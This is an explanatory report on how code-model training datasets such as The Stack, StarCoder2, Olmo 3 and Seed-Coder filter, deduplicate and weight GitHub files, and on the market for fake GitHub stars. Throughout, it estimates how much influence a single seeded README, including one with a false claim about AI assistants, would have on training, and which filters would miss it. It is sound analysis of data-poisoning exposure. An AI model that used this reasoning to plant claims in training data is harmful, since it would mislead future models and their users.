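Another option is to keep the oldest copy, which would protect the teacher in most cases but depends on reliable dates. Hugging Face uses the age of the repository, and an old repository can contain a text that its owner copied last week. The date of the commit that added the file would be better evidence, although Git, the software that records the changes, accepts whatever date the author's computer gives it. The oldest copy may also be out of date.

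Developers could also compare whole repositories instead of individual files when removing duplicates. More variants of the same guide would then survive, including the original. But Huang and colleagues found that removing duplicate files gave better models than removing duplicate repositories, so protecting the variants this way would make the models worse.

### OpenCoder's stricter match

For OpenCoder, Huang and colleagues applied the star rule twice. They first looked for exact copies, which made up nearly 75% of all files, and kept the one with the most stars and the latest commit. They then used the same preference for near-duplicates. The choice affects the text that is kept only for near-duplicates, since exact copies are identical.

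But the teacher's guide might fare differently there. Huang and colleagues gave each file a fingerprint of 2,048 numbers and divided it into 16 bands of 128. The software considers two files a possible match only if all the numbers in at least one band agree. For files with similarity s, the chance of this is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b,

where b is the number of bands and r the number of values in each. With 16 bands of 128, the chance for the guide and its altered copy is about one in ten billion. Two files would need a similarity of about 0.98 to have an even chance of matching. Both versions of the guide would therefore stay in the data, whatever their stars.

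The two settings may be swapped in the paper. With 128 bands of 16, the two versions of the guide would match 99.5% of the time, and files would have an even chance of matching at a similarity of 0.72, close to the usual threshold. Huang and colleagues report that the step removed only 6% of the file volume, which fits the stricter settings, as printed, somewhat better. The effect of a rule that prefers starred copies can therefore depend heavily on settings that few readers would notice.

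### How often the dataset credits the wrong repository

The closest evidence on displaced originals concerns exact copies. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) compared version 2 with World of Code, a research archive of the change histories of nearly all public projects. They looked up the project in which each file in the dataset first appeared.

Of the 583 million files checked, 90 million appeared in more than one project. For 67% of those, the repository recorded in The Stack was not the earliest one. The figure was 62% in a smaller version of the dataset for training.

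This shows that the recorded repository is a poor guide to where a text comes from. Jahanshahi and Mockus didn't test why the repositories differed, so it doesn't show that star ranking caused the difference. It also doesn't show that anyone's text was replaced, since the copies were identical.

Among the files with a wrongly identified origin, 37% had a different licence status in the earliest project. About 2.9 million files came from projects with restrictive licences, and The Stack listed roughly a million of these as permissive. The licence check can miss a restriction when someone copies a file without its licence. These numbers are estimates because Jahanshahi and Mockus assumed that a project's licence applies to all its files, which isn't always true.

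Tracing each file to its earliest commit would correct many of these errors, but it would miss altered copies, because the search matches only identical files and changing a single comma makes a new file. Developers would have to group near-duplicates first and then find the earliest file in each group.

Jahanshahi and Mockus also worried about old files. They found newer versions of 17% of the files in the dataset. In the smaller training version, nearly 20,000 files had a later version whose description mentioned fixing a known security hole. They propose replacing old files with newer versions, using changes made in any public project.

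Keeping the most recently updated copy makes sense for code, where the update may be a security fix. It can work badly for prose, because a later version often just expresses a different opinion. For the teacher's guide, it would be worse than choosing by stars, because someone else could edit the guide in their own repository and the altered copy could be chosen without having any stars.

### Opting out

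Authors who want their repositories left out of The Stack can check whether it includes them with BigCode's search tool, "Am I in The Stack?". To have them removed, they open a request on GitHub, which lets BigCode verify that they are the owners. The request can cover all of their repositories or only some, as well as individual commits and discussion threads. BigCode stores the request so that the material stays out of later versions too.

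Few people have asked for their code to be removed. Before training StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues announced a deadline of 20 November 2023 for removal requests. By then, 91 users and organisations had made requests covering 1,561 repositories and 22,066 files, roughly one file in 30,000. The number is weak evidence of how many developers object, since most of them probably never heard of the deadline.

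BigCode originally planned an update every three months, and Hugging Face now removes the repositories before each patch release of version 3. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* also requires people who download the first version to switch to the latest usable one. This seems hard to enforce once people have the files.

In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the page for version 2, a developer called arborelia objected that Hugging Face was still distributing release 2.0.1, which contained code they had asked to have removed. According to the search tool, the code was gone from release 2.1. They also complained that StarCoder2 had been trained on the older release, and argued that copyright shouldn't depend on authors opting out. This is one developer's account, but it shows that removing code from a new release achieves little while the previous one is still available.

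Version 3 makes withdrawal harder in one respect, because it contains the text of the files. Everyone who has downloaded it has a complete copy that no later request can change. Version 2 contained only identifiers, and its users had to fetch the files from Software Heritage's archive.

Opting out also covers only the repositories an author owns. The teacher can withdraw the backup guide, but not the altered copy in the other user's repository. If Hugging Face then builds a new version without the teacher's repository, the altered copy will have one fewer rival when copies are compared by stars.

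## StarCoder2: how much README and documentation prose is trained on

The licence check and near-duplicate removal leave a great deal of prose in The Stack. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024) lists the sizes of 32 popular languages in the repository files used to train the largest StarCoder2 model, which has 15 billion parameters. Markdown is the largest of the 32, with 244 of 1,923 GB, ahead of C++ with 211 GB. It also has the most files, 81 million of 528 million.

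These Markdown files include manuals, changelogs, course notes and blog posts as well as READMEs, and the paper has no separate figure for READMEs. The average file is about 3,000 bytes, or roughly 500 words.

### Why Markdown came first

Markdown ranks first partly because Lozhkov and colleagues downsampled Java from 480 GB and JavaScript from 277 GB to 200 GB each, to represent the biggest languages more evenly. Without those cuts, Markdown would have ranked third.

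They cut HTML, the format of web pages, to 100 GB but kept all the Markdown that had passed their filters. They expected Markdown to contain more documentation about code, and HTML to be mostly ordinary web pages. The decision rested on this expectation rather than on an ablation. (The text of the paper puts the Markdown at 254 GB, ten more than its table.)

The filters also removed few Markdown files. Of the 82.8 million left after near-duplicate removal, 98% reached the training data. Only 6% of HTML files did, because of the size limit and a rule that at least a fifth of each file must be visible text. So whether a README in The Stack v2 reached the training data depended almost entirely on the licence check and on which copy was kept when there were duplicates.

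Lozhkov and colleagues trained the two smaller StarCoder2 models on only 17 programming languages, reasoning that a small model has less room for variety. They still included Markdown and several other documentation formats, so Markdown probably makes up a larger share of the smaller models' data than of the largest model's.

Hugging Face used nearly the same filters for The Stack v3 and again limited the largest markup and data formats. It lists XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript as the limited languages, but not Markdown.

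### Plain text and the name "readme"

Some READMEs are written in plain text instead of Markdown. Lozhkov and colleagues filtered plain text much more strictly than Markdown, since many text files on GitHub are really data. They kept a text file only if it had no more than 512 lines and its name either was "readme", "notes", "todo", "description" or "cmakelists", or contained the word "requirement".

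The student's photograph README passes in either format. An essay about AI would pass as essay.md but not as essay.txt, although the words are the same.

Huang and colleagues applied the same filename rule when they built the data for OpenCoder. It kept 3% of the volume of GitHub's text files, according to an appendix to their paper. They wanted to keep more because these files contain a lot of knowledge about programming, but much of the text was unrelated to code, and they thought it would interfere with learning about code. So they trained a fastText model, a small and fast text classifier, to pick out the code-related files, and it recovered another 7%.

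The paper's main text gives the result as 178 GB of code-related text and mentions only the classifier. It is unclear whether the 178 GB includes the files that the filename rule kept. If it does, those files account for about 53 GB of it; if not, they add about 76 GB.

The paper's breakdown of the finished dataset doesn't list this text separately. Huang and colleagues got about 74 billion tokens from 330 GB of web pages. At that rate, 178 GB would be about 40 billion tokens, or 4% of their 960 billion.

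OpenCoder's classifier is an obstacle for some seeded claims because it tests whether a text is related to code, and a manifesto on the character of AI systems might fail. But the student's sentence about AI assistants is in a file named README, which the filename rule keeps whatever its subject. Huang and colleagues also class Markdown as a text format, so the same two tests may have applied to Markdown files. If so, OpenCoder was much stricter with prose than StarCoder2.

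### The separate documentation set

Lozhkov and colleagues also collected documentation from outside the repositories. This set has 1.6 billion tokens, only 0.2% of the full mix. Hugging Face lists 59,733 documents in it, totaling 5.4 GB. The documents are long, averaging about 27,000 tokens, because the developers joined each website's pages into one document.

The documentation set has 3.4 bytes per token. If the Markdown has the same ratio, its 244 GB is about 72 billion tokens, which is 8% of the mix and 45 times as many as the documentation set has.

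Anyone can put a Markdown file on GitHub, but a library needed some popularity for its documentation to be included in the documentation set. The developers first took the names of the most popular libraries on 13 package managers from libraries.io, a website that indexes software libraries (packages of code for other programmers to reuse). Package managers are services from which programmers install libraries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

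The StarCoder2 team then searched package managers for each library's homepage and crawled the documentation they found there. If a library had no dedicated documentation, they used the README on its package manager page. For Python libraries they preferred Read the Docs, a site that hosts software manuals, because its versions are usually more complete. A program removed menus and other repeated page elements, converted the rest to Markdown and dropped near-identical pages within each site.

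Lozhkov and colleagues also crawled 23 hand-picked websites for the set, including the TensorFlow and Qt manuals, and added 3,541 free programming books. They took more pages from existing web crawls by searching for typical pieces of code and for web addresses containing "docs.". This last source involved the least human choice, since nobody had to pick the site or rank the project.

### Does the popularity ranking count stars?

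Lozhkov and colleagues don't say which libraries.io ranking they used. The site's main one is SourceRank, which orders its search results. *Overview*, the documentation of libraries.io, gives the formula. A library earns or loses points for about two dozen things, up to a maximum of around 30. The parts that matter here are

½ · log(stars) + 2 · log(dependent projects) + log(dependent repositories).

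A dependent project is another library that needs this one to work, and a dependent repository is any repository that needs it. A library also gets one point each for having a README, having a valid licence and being more than six months old.

Stars count, but not for much. Because of the logarithms, each additional star adds less than the one before. Going from 10 stars to 1,000 adds 2.3 points if the logarithm is natural and 1 point if it is base 10 (*Overview* doesn't specify). Doubling the number of dependent projects has the same effect as multiplying stars by 16.

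The developers may instead have sorted by the number of dependent repositories alone, in which case stars played no part. Tidelift's *revealing a world of hidden dependencies with libraries* calls this count perhaps the best single measure of a package's popularity and ranks it above downloads, stars and forks.

Either way, libraries.io only lists libraries that are on a package manager, so a repository with only a README would not qualify, however many stars it had. At most, fake stars could have slightly affected which libraries entered a set that makes up 0.2% of the training data.

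### Which safeguards covered which text

Lozhkov and colleagues did not process all their sources in the same way.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Near-duplicate removal | Malware scan | Opt-out | Removal of personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files, including Markdown | 775.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notebooks | 32.7 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Pull requests | 19.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
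| Discussion threads on GitHub | 11.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation | 1.6 | Yes | No | No | Names, keys, e-mails |
| Scientific papers | 30.3 | No | No | No | E-mails |
| Mathematical web pages | 14.4 | No | No | No | Names, keys, e-mails |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 | No | No | No | No |
| Small maths and coding sets | 5.8 | No | No | No | No |

Another 6 billion tokens, of program code in a form that compilers use internally, complete the 913 billion.

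The developers scanned the files for malware with ClamAV, a free virus scanner, using extra signatures (patterns that identify known malware) from a security group. They left out the signatures most likely to match harmless files. They removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

The scanner flagged 2,736 Markdown files, about one for every 30,000 in the training data. Some of the most common signatures were for spam, so a file of pure prose can match, but only if it resembles something the security group has already catalogued. A new false claim in ordinary sentences would not match, and neither would most insecure code, since a program with a security hole is not itself malware.

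The documentation set did not go through this scan, although manuals contain commands and code for readers to copy. A harmful command would have been scanned in a repository but not in a popular library's documentation.

The opt-out didn't cover documentation either. If the maintainer of a popular library asked BigCode to remove its repository, BigCode deleted the repository's files but had no matching step for text from the library's homepage or package manager. The library's README could therefore have stayed in the training data through one of those sources.

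A model called StarPII replaces personal data with placeholders. In documentation, the developers used it only for names, access keys and e-mail addresses. This can interfere with a seeded claim. If a README accuses a named person of fraud, StarCoder2 may be trained on a placeholder instead of the name. A claim about a company or about AI assistants in general would be unaffected.

For The Stack v3, Hugging Face again ran StarPII on the training set, but it lists no malware scan and warns that the data may contain malicious code. It left out the documentation set, pull requests and discussion threads. It did not remove personal data from the full version 3 corpus, which is for researchers who want to do their own filtering.

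### No step checks whether prose is true

None of the steps Lozhkov and colleagues list for StarCoder2 tests whether a README or manual is accurate. The closest thing to such a test was for Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

The developers had Meta's chat model Llama 2 grade 20,000 pairs of questions and answers from 1 to 10. The instructions placed answers with significant inaccuracies at the bottom of the scale. Grading all 11 million questions this way would have been expensive, so they used the grades to train a much smaller classifier.

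The 10,000 pairs with the highest grades served as good examples. The bad examples were answers from the other 10,000 pairs, each attached to a different question chosen at random. A classifier trained on these examples learns to recognise whether an answer belongs to its question. An inaccurate answer can still belong to its question, so most of the attention to accuracy was probably lost at this step.

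StarCoder2's training data included the number of upvotes on each Stack Overflow answer, so the model could learn how popular answers differ from unpopular ones. It included no such popularity signal for repositories. For GitHub discussion threads, the StarCoder2 team used the number of participants as a sign of quality. They mostly kept threads with at least two participants and dropped long monologues by a single user.

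The developers checked for substance only in conversations, where other people's reactions are easy to count, and applied no comparable test to READMEs. They treated a Markdown file as documentation because of its format.

### The weight of one README

Suppose a README has 1,000 tokens, a little more than the average Markdown file. Its share of training is

share = n · r / T,

where n is its length in tokens, r is the number of times the model trains on it, and T is the total number of tokens in training. For the largest StarCoder2 model, n is 1,000, r is 4.49 and T is 4.1 trillion. The share is about one part in 900 million, the same as 1,000 tokens out of the 913 billion unique ones.

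At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program adjusts the weights slightly. The largest StarCoder2 model trained for a million steps, with 4.1 million tokens in each batch. The README was in four or five of those batches, making up about 1/4,100 of the text each time, and had no direct effect on the weights in the other steps.

A model may still learn from a README even if READMEs make up a small share of its training data. If the README describes an obscure library, it may be the only text on the subject, so nothing else in the data will contradict it. A sentence about how AI assistants behave is likely to have less effect, because the data contains far more text on that subject.

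Some texts also enter the training data from more than one source. The README of a popular library could be in both the repository data and the documentation set. Pull requests add further copies, because the developers included some of the files that each pull request changes. Those files contain 7.3 GB of Markdown. Lozhkov and colleagues describe removing duplicates within each of these sources, but not across them.

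### The same README in a general-purpose model

A code model is a favourable case for a README, since general-purpose models train mainly on web text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the full recipe for a family of such models from the Allen Institute for AI. The pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4,510 | 76.1% |
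| Academic PDFs | 805 | 13.6% |
| GitHub files | 409 | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with their formulas | 51 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 | 0.04% |

The GitHub files come from Stack-Edu, a subset of The Stack v2 selected for educational value. It has only 137 billion tokens, so Ettinger and colleagues repeated it about three times on average to reach 409 billion. If the 1,000-token README is in Stack-Edu and the model trains on it three times, it makes up 3,000 of 5.93 trillion tokens, or about one part in 2 billion. That is a bit less than half its share in StarCoder2.

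If a README passes the developers' selection, it is diluted less than the size of the training mix would suggest, because repeating the data during training offsets some of the dilution. Each file the developers reject also increases the share of those that remain.

Markdown probably gets fewer than three repetitions. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models (30 million parameters each) on different data mixes and used their test results to predict the best mix. For GitHub files, they fixed the total amount and varied only the proportions of languages. The resulting mix favoured Python over Java and Markdown, and gave modest improvements on all but two of the coding tests.

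How much weight a README gets depends partly on which tests the developers care about. Python files are more useful than prose for teaching a model to write Python. When Ettinger and colleagues emphasized answering questions, mathematics or coding, they got different mixes, each better for the chosen task. Truth matters in this procedure only if false text lowers the scores, and one false README is much too small to do that.

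Ettinger and colleagues also avoided repeating any part of the data more than about four to seven times, and Lozhkov and colleagues aimed for no more than about five passes.

A README can make up a much larger share of the training data in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining in which developers use selected data to strengthen particular abilities. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens, 10% of them from Stack-Edu. Ettinger and colleagues sampled from the Stack-Edu files with the highest grades for educational value. A 1,000-token README included in the mix would be one part in 100 million, twenty times its share in pretraining. An unremarkable README would probably be left out.

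The table compares these cases. For Olmo 3's pretraining, it assumes the average repetition for GitHub files.

| Training data | Times in training | Share of a 1,000-token README |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, 3 billion parameters | 5.0 | 1 in 620 million |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion parameters | 5.3 | 1 in 660 million |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion parameters | 4.5 | 1 in 910 million |
| The Stack v3 alone | Depends on the developer | 1 in 4.9 billion |
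| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 1 in 4 billion |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 1, if selected | 1 in 100 million |

A single text carries less weight in training as datasets grow. A developer who trained on all 4.9 trillion tokens of The Stack v3 would give each README less than a fifth of the weight it had in the largest StarCoder2 model.

OLMo 2, the previous generation, did have a star threshold. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a text was in a model's training data, OLMo 2's developers took code from StarCoder's dataset and kept only repositories with at least two stars. This would have excluded the student's README, whose repository had no stars. The developers also dropped files in which a single word made up more than 30% of the text.

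A two-star minimum is very easy to meet, since two classmates could have starred the student's project. But it can still exclude a lot of text, judging by the many unstarred files in SantaCoder's data. Olmo 3's developers relied on a classifier that grades each file's educational value based on its content.

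## Seed-Coder: files scored by a model, commits chosen by popularity

A few months before Olmo 3, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also chose files by their content. *Seed-Coder* (2025), the report on its family of 8-billion-parameter code models, describes how ByteDance used a language model to grade files from GitHub, ignoring their repositories' star counts. But for another part of the training data, the company accepted only repositories with at least 100 stars.

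The Seed-Coder report argues that hand-written filter rules are hard to maintain and often conflict. Programmers disagree about what good code looks like, and a rule can only test what someone has defined. One example is a short function that describes the temperature. Most rules would accept it because it is neatly formatted and has a full explanation at the top, but one line checks whether the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is never true.

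### How the scorer works

ByteDance first removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, which cut the raw data by about 98%. It then randomly sampled 222,066 files in 21 languages, including 8,845 Markdown files, and had DeepSeek-V2-Chat grade each one from 0 to 10 with an explanation.

ByteDance then trained a smaller model on the grades, as StarCoder2's developers had done for Stack Overflow. This quality scorer has 1.3 billion parameters and predicts only the number, not the explanation. ByteDance ran it on the whole GitHub dataset and dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 10%, which left about 1 trillion tokens in 89 languages, including Markdown.

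The idea goes back at least to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), which used GPT-4 to grade about 100,000 code samples for their educational value to beginners.

ByteDance checked its scorer on 1,178 other files. The mean absolute error is

MAE = (1/N) · Σ |predicted grade − DeepSeek's grade|,

where N is the number of files. It came to 0.91 points. When ByteDance worked out the error separately for each of the 11 grades and averaged the results, it came to 1.37, so the scorer must be less accurate on the rarer grades. The report also mentions trouble recognising files that deserve a zero, which is awkward for a filter meant to remove the worst files.

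Both figures measure agreement with DeepSeek. GPT-4 Turbo gave similar grades, so the grades are less likely to reflect one model's quirks, but two models can have the same biases.

### What earns a high grade

The grading prompt has four criteria. Readable code has comments, good names and consistent formatting. Modular code consists of functions that each do one clear job. Clear code avoids repetition and leftover debugging lines. Reusable code has no syntax or logical errors and does something complete that would be useful in other projects.

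Some files get a zero whatever their other merits: configuration files, data files, automatically generated code and files with "little to none effective logic".

The last of these could have excluded many READMEs. ByteDance used the same prompt for every language, so DeepSeek scored Markdown files as code, and a README of pure prose has no program logic. The report also lists documents among the material ByteDance wanted to exclude. But Markdown is listed among the languages in the final data, and the scorer often misjudged files that should have scored zero. The report doesn't give scores by language, so it is unclear how many READMEs were kept.

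ByteDance tested the filters by tracking benchmark results during two pretraining runs, one on data that had passed only minimal rules and one on data that had also passed model-based filters. The report presents the resulting curves as evidence that the filters work, but its text gives no scores. ByteDance didn't report a run that instead dropped the least-starred tenth of the files, so the experiment can't show whether filtering by grade works better than filtering by stars.

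### Stack-Edu cuts most of the Markdown

The evidence is better for Stack-Edu, the source of the GitHub files in Olmo 3. In *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe building it at Hugging Face from the 15 largest programming languages in StarCoder2's training data. They used the chat model Llama 3 to grade samples from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching programming. They then trained a classifier for each language and generally kept files with a grade of at least 3.

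Seed-Coder tested the filter by further training a partly trained model, once on the original files and once on the filtered ones. The scores are percentages on HumanEval for Python and on translations of it for the other languages.

| Language | Tokens before (billions) | Tokens after (billions) | Share kept | Score, original → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 43% | 20.7 → 25.6 |
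| C++ | 69.7 | 16.0 | 23% | 16.7 → 24.8 |
| JavaScript | 45.3 | 11.1 | 25% | 18.2 → 22.4 |
| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 92% | 17.6 → 22.7 |
| Markdown | 80.4 | 14.0 | 17% | No test |

SantaCoder's star filter removed 69% of the data and lowered the scores, but when the Stack-Edu filter removed even more of the C++ and JavaScript, the scores rose. Each run used about 14 billion tokens per language, so the model repeated almost no data in these four languages. This avoids most of the doubt about data quantity in the star experiments.

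The gains may still overstate the filter's benefit, because the grading prompt gives a fourth point to files that resemble a school exercise or a tutorial, much like HumanEval's puzzles. It is also odd that the Java score rose by 5 points when the filter removed only 8% of the Java files. Perhaps the better files in other languages helped, because the model trained on all of them together.

The filter removed a larger share of Markdown than of any other language, although StarCoder2's developers had kept nearly all of it. No benchmark in the test set covers Markdown, so the team chose the threshold by looking at the files.

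The student's photograph README would probably fail here, because installation instructions don't teach much programming. A step-by-step lesson on renaming files in Python would have a much better chance. Neither file would need a star to pass.

Ettinger and colleagues tried several ways of sampling from Stack-Edu for Olmo 3. Taking the top-graded files in each language gave worse results on coding tests than a method that mixed grades.

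### A well-written README with a false claim

Suppose the student rewrites the README as a clear tutorial with headings and sample code. The new README says that the program never changes the original photographs, but the program overwrites them. Would a quality scorer detect the error?

The published prompts suggest that it wouldn't. Neither Seed-Coder's prompt nor Stack-Edu's has a criterion for factual truth. The closest is Seed-Coder's rule against logical errors, which might catch a mistake in the sample code. DeepSeek couldn't check the promise about the photographs, because it received only the language and contents of one file at a time, and the program is in another file.

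ByteDance also found that layout could affect its graders' scores. When it scored web pages about programming in a similar way, documentation sites and online shops consistently got high grades for their tidy, standardised layout, while forums got lower grades even when their content was valuable. ByteDance therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of site, which corrects the balance between them but doesn't separate true pages from false ones.

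The false README would therefore probably score about as well as an honest one, though this is unproven. A grading model might use its general knowledge to mark down a glaring falsehood without being asked, but the small scorer learned only from the numerical scores, not the explanations. Outsiders could test this directly with the Stack-Edu classifiers that Hugging Face has published, by replacing one true sentence with a false one in each of a few hundred READMEs and comparing the scores.

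ByteDance did select for accuracy at a later stage, when it trained its model on about 3 million examples of instructions and answers and used another model to grade the answers solely on correctness. For some of these examples, ByteDance gave language models Markdown files as raw material for writing instructions. A README can thus influence a model indirectly, through examples that another model based on it, but those answers are checked for correctness in a way the README itself never was.

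### Commits from popular repositories

For Seed-Coder's training data, ByteDance also collected 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories that each had at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance activity. According to the report's introduction, ByteDance used model-based filters on commits too, but the section on commits gives only these four minimums.

A student could meet two of the requirements alone by working on the photograph program for a few months, but the stars and forks depend on other accounts. The Seed-Coder report calls the selected repositories high-quality but includes no test of whether the star minimum improved the model.

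Each training example starts with the commit message and some context, and the model has to predict which files changed and how. The context includes the repository's README from before the change, a list of its folders, and the five files that a search program ranks as most relevant.

This could repeat a popular project's README far more often than ordinary pretraining does. The 140,000 repositories average about 530 commits each. If only a tenth of a project's commits ended up in the training data, its README could still appear about 50 times, compared with four or five times in the training of the largest StarCoder2 model. The training format creates this repetition, which near-duplicate removal normally prevents.

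The real number is hard to determine. After removing duplicates and processing the rest, ByteDance had about 100 billion tokens of commit data. Over 74 million commits, that would average 1,350 tokens each, too few for a typical README and five other files, so ByteDance must have dropped many commits or shortened the context. It is also unclear whether the model had to predict the README text or only the changes that followed. If it predicted only the changes, it would mainly learn how to use READMEs, and a claim in one would affect it much less.

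Seed-Coder judged ordinary files without regard to stars, but an obscure project's README could not appear in the commit data. ByteDance used the commit data only in the last trillion of the model's 6 trillion pretraining tokens, along with its highest-graded files.

### Coding tasks for reinforcement learning

Star minimums are also common in collections of coding tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. A typical task comes from a bug report on GitHub. The model edits the repository and earns the reward if the project's tests then pass.

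*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 32,000 such tasks in 20 programming languages. Repositories in major languages such as Python and Java needed 25 stars and 15 closed issues (resolved bug reports or requests). Those in rarer languages needed only 10 stars and one closed issue, to avoid losing most of the few available.

Their reason is mainly to avoid wasted work. An AI agent has to install a project and get its tests running before the project can supply tasks, and many projects never yield a usable one. The stricter rules kept about 20% of the repositories and 80% of the tasks. This result supports a threshold better than a general appeal to quality does, although the figures don't separate the effect of stars from that of closed issues.

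Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) required five stars for the 45,320 Python environments in *daVinci-Env*, as "a proxy for community validation and project maturity". *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a general-purpose model, describes requiring more than 10 stars and two merged pull requests. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), which presents a system for generating coding tasks, looks for evidence that people use a project, for example more than 100 stars.

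| Data | Minimum stars | Other signs of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Coder's commits | 100 | 10 forks, 100 commits, 100 days |
| *SWE-Bench++* | More than 100 | Recent commits |
| *SWE-rebench V2*, major languages | 25 | 15 closed issues |
| *SWE-rebench V2*, rarer languages | 10 | 1 closed issue |
| *JoyAI-LLM Flash* | More than 10 | 2 merged pull requests |
| *daVinci-Env* | 5 | A pull request linked to an issue |

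Star counts can also help add variety. For *ProgramGym* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents rebuild whole programs, researchers split their GitHub searches by language and star count so that the candidates varied in popularity.

These collections feed into current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists SWE-rebench V2 as one source of candidate tasks for reinforcement learning.

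A README has a different role in this kind of training because the reward depends on whether the tests pass. The model may open the README during a task, but training doesn't directly push it to reproduce the text. Fu and colleagues used an agent that read READMEs for installation instructions, and they kept a task only if the finished environment worked. Wrong instructions would tend to cause failed builds, but a sentence about the honesty of AI assistants would have no effect.

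### What closed laboratories disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done so, but none of the three summaries explains how the company selects repositories.

Of the summaries from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, only Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, names GitHub. It mentions specialised datasets available through platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and lists open-source software and technical documentation among the material from web crawls. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions source code and technical documentation, and describes filtering for quality and safety and removing duplicates. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the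 Gemini 3 Pro family, mentions software code and similar processing.

None of the three companies' summaries mentions stars or open-source licences, so readers can't tell whether each company uses a strict star threshold, a quality scorer or neither.

Other developers are similarly vague. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, had found 39 summaries by early August 2026, before OpenAI published the one for GPT-6 Astra. The group reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most earned about a C for transparency, and that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the official template asks for them.

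The three companies do describe one way to opt out. Their crawlers generally follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away. That doesn't help the student much, because GitHub controls the file for github.com, and a robots.txt inside a repository has no effect on crawlers visiting the site.

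## The market for fake GitHub stars

A star threshold only makes sense if stars come from people who liked a project or wanted to find it again, but some stars come from sellers. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade with StarScout, a program that searches GitHub's public records for suspicious patterns of starring. The study found about six million suspected fake stars, mostly on short-lived repositories that appear to have spread malware.

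### Prices and motives

In July 2024, He and colleagues found seven sellers of fake GitHub stars through a Google search. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $1.62 per star, and minimum orders from 20 to 100 stars. Some sellers promised instant delivery, while the slowest took up to a month.

Projects also get fake stars without buying them. Some users star each other's projects through exchange platforms or chat groups, and some projects offer gifts for stars, as the database project OceanBase did in 2021. Hao He and colleagues count these stars as fake too, because they don't show that anyone liked or used the project.

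Startups buy stars to impress investors, some of whom treat the count as evidence that a product is viable. Programmers looking for work may buy them to make their profiles more impressive. People who distribute malware buy them to make a day-old repository look established.

Estimates of the money involved are incomplete. In a post about the trade, Saxena cites a 2020 Tsinghua University study that put the profits of promoters in Chinese chat groups at $3.4 to $4.4 million a year. This estimate covers only one part of the market and predates its fastest growth.

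### How StarScout finds suspicious stars

StarScout uses GH Archive, the log of public events on GitHub. As of January 2025, the archive contained 326 million stars and 6.7 billion other events, covering 331 million repositories and 63.9 million users. He and colleagues searched events from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns.

The first is an account that gives a single star and takes at most one other action, in the same repository on the same day. Many real people also sign up, star a friend's project and never return, so StarScout ignores this pattern unless a repository has at least 50 such stars. He and colleagues chose 50 because sellers often had a minimum order of that size.

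The second pattern is a group of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. A seller who controls many accounts will probably use them again for the next customer. StarScout looks for a set of accounts U and a set of repositories R such that

|U| ≥ 50 and |R| ≥ 10, and every repository in R received stars from at least 25 accounts in U within 30 days.

The 25 accounts can differ from one repository to the next. If a seller has 60 accounts and uses a random 30 for each of 12 customers, few if any of the accounts will have starred all 12 repositories, but the group still matches.

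Checking every possible group of accounts would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, a method Facebook has used to find fake likes. CopyCatch starts from one repository, looks for accounts that starred it around the same time, adds other repositories that these accounts starred together, and keeps adjusting the group and the time window. This is fast but can miss groups. StarScout runs it on overlapping six-month blocks to avoid losing a group whose activity crosses a boundary.

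A repository can receive fake stars without having bought any. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, gives the example of Microsoft's code editor VS Code. StarScout flagged 1,143 of its roughly 97,000 stars, but they were scattered over the years and made no visible difference. The accounts probably starred a famous project to look normal.

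To remove such cases, StarScout's clean-up step keeps a repository only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up more than half of its new stars. Suspected fake stars must also make up more than 10% of all the stars the repository ever received. Hao He and colleagues call what remains fake star campaigns.

### Why there are several totals

The six million in the paper's title is the total before the clean-up, so it includes stars on projects like VS Code. The 3.81 million left after the clean-up is the better estimate of how many stars people bought or otherwise arranged for their own repositories.

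The first version had a lower total mainly because its data ended in October 2024. A later version added another six-month block, which ran to December.

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | October 2024 | December 2024 |
| Suspected fake stars before clean-up | 4.53 million | 6.0 million |
| From accounts with almost no other activity | 0.95 million | 1.06 million |
| From groups starring together | 3.58 million | 4.93 million |
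| Repositories before clean-up | 22,915 | 26,254 |
| Repositories with campaigns | 15,835 | 18,617 |
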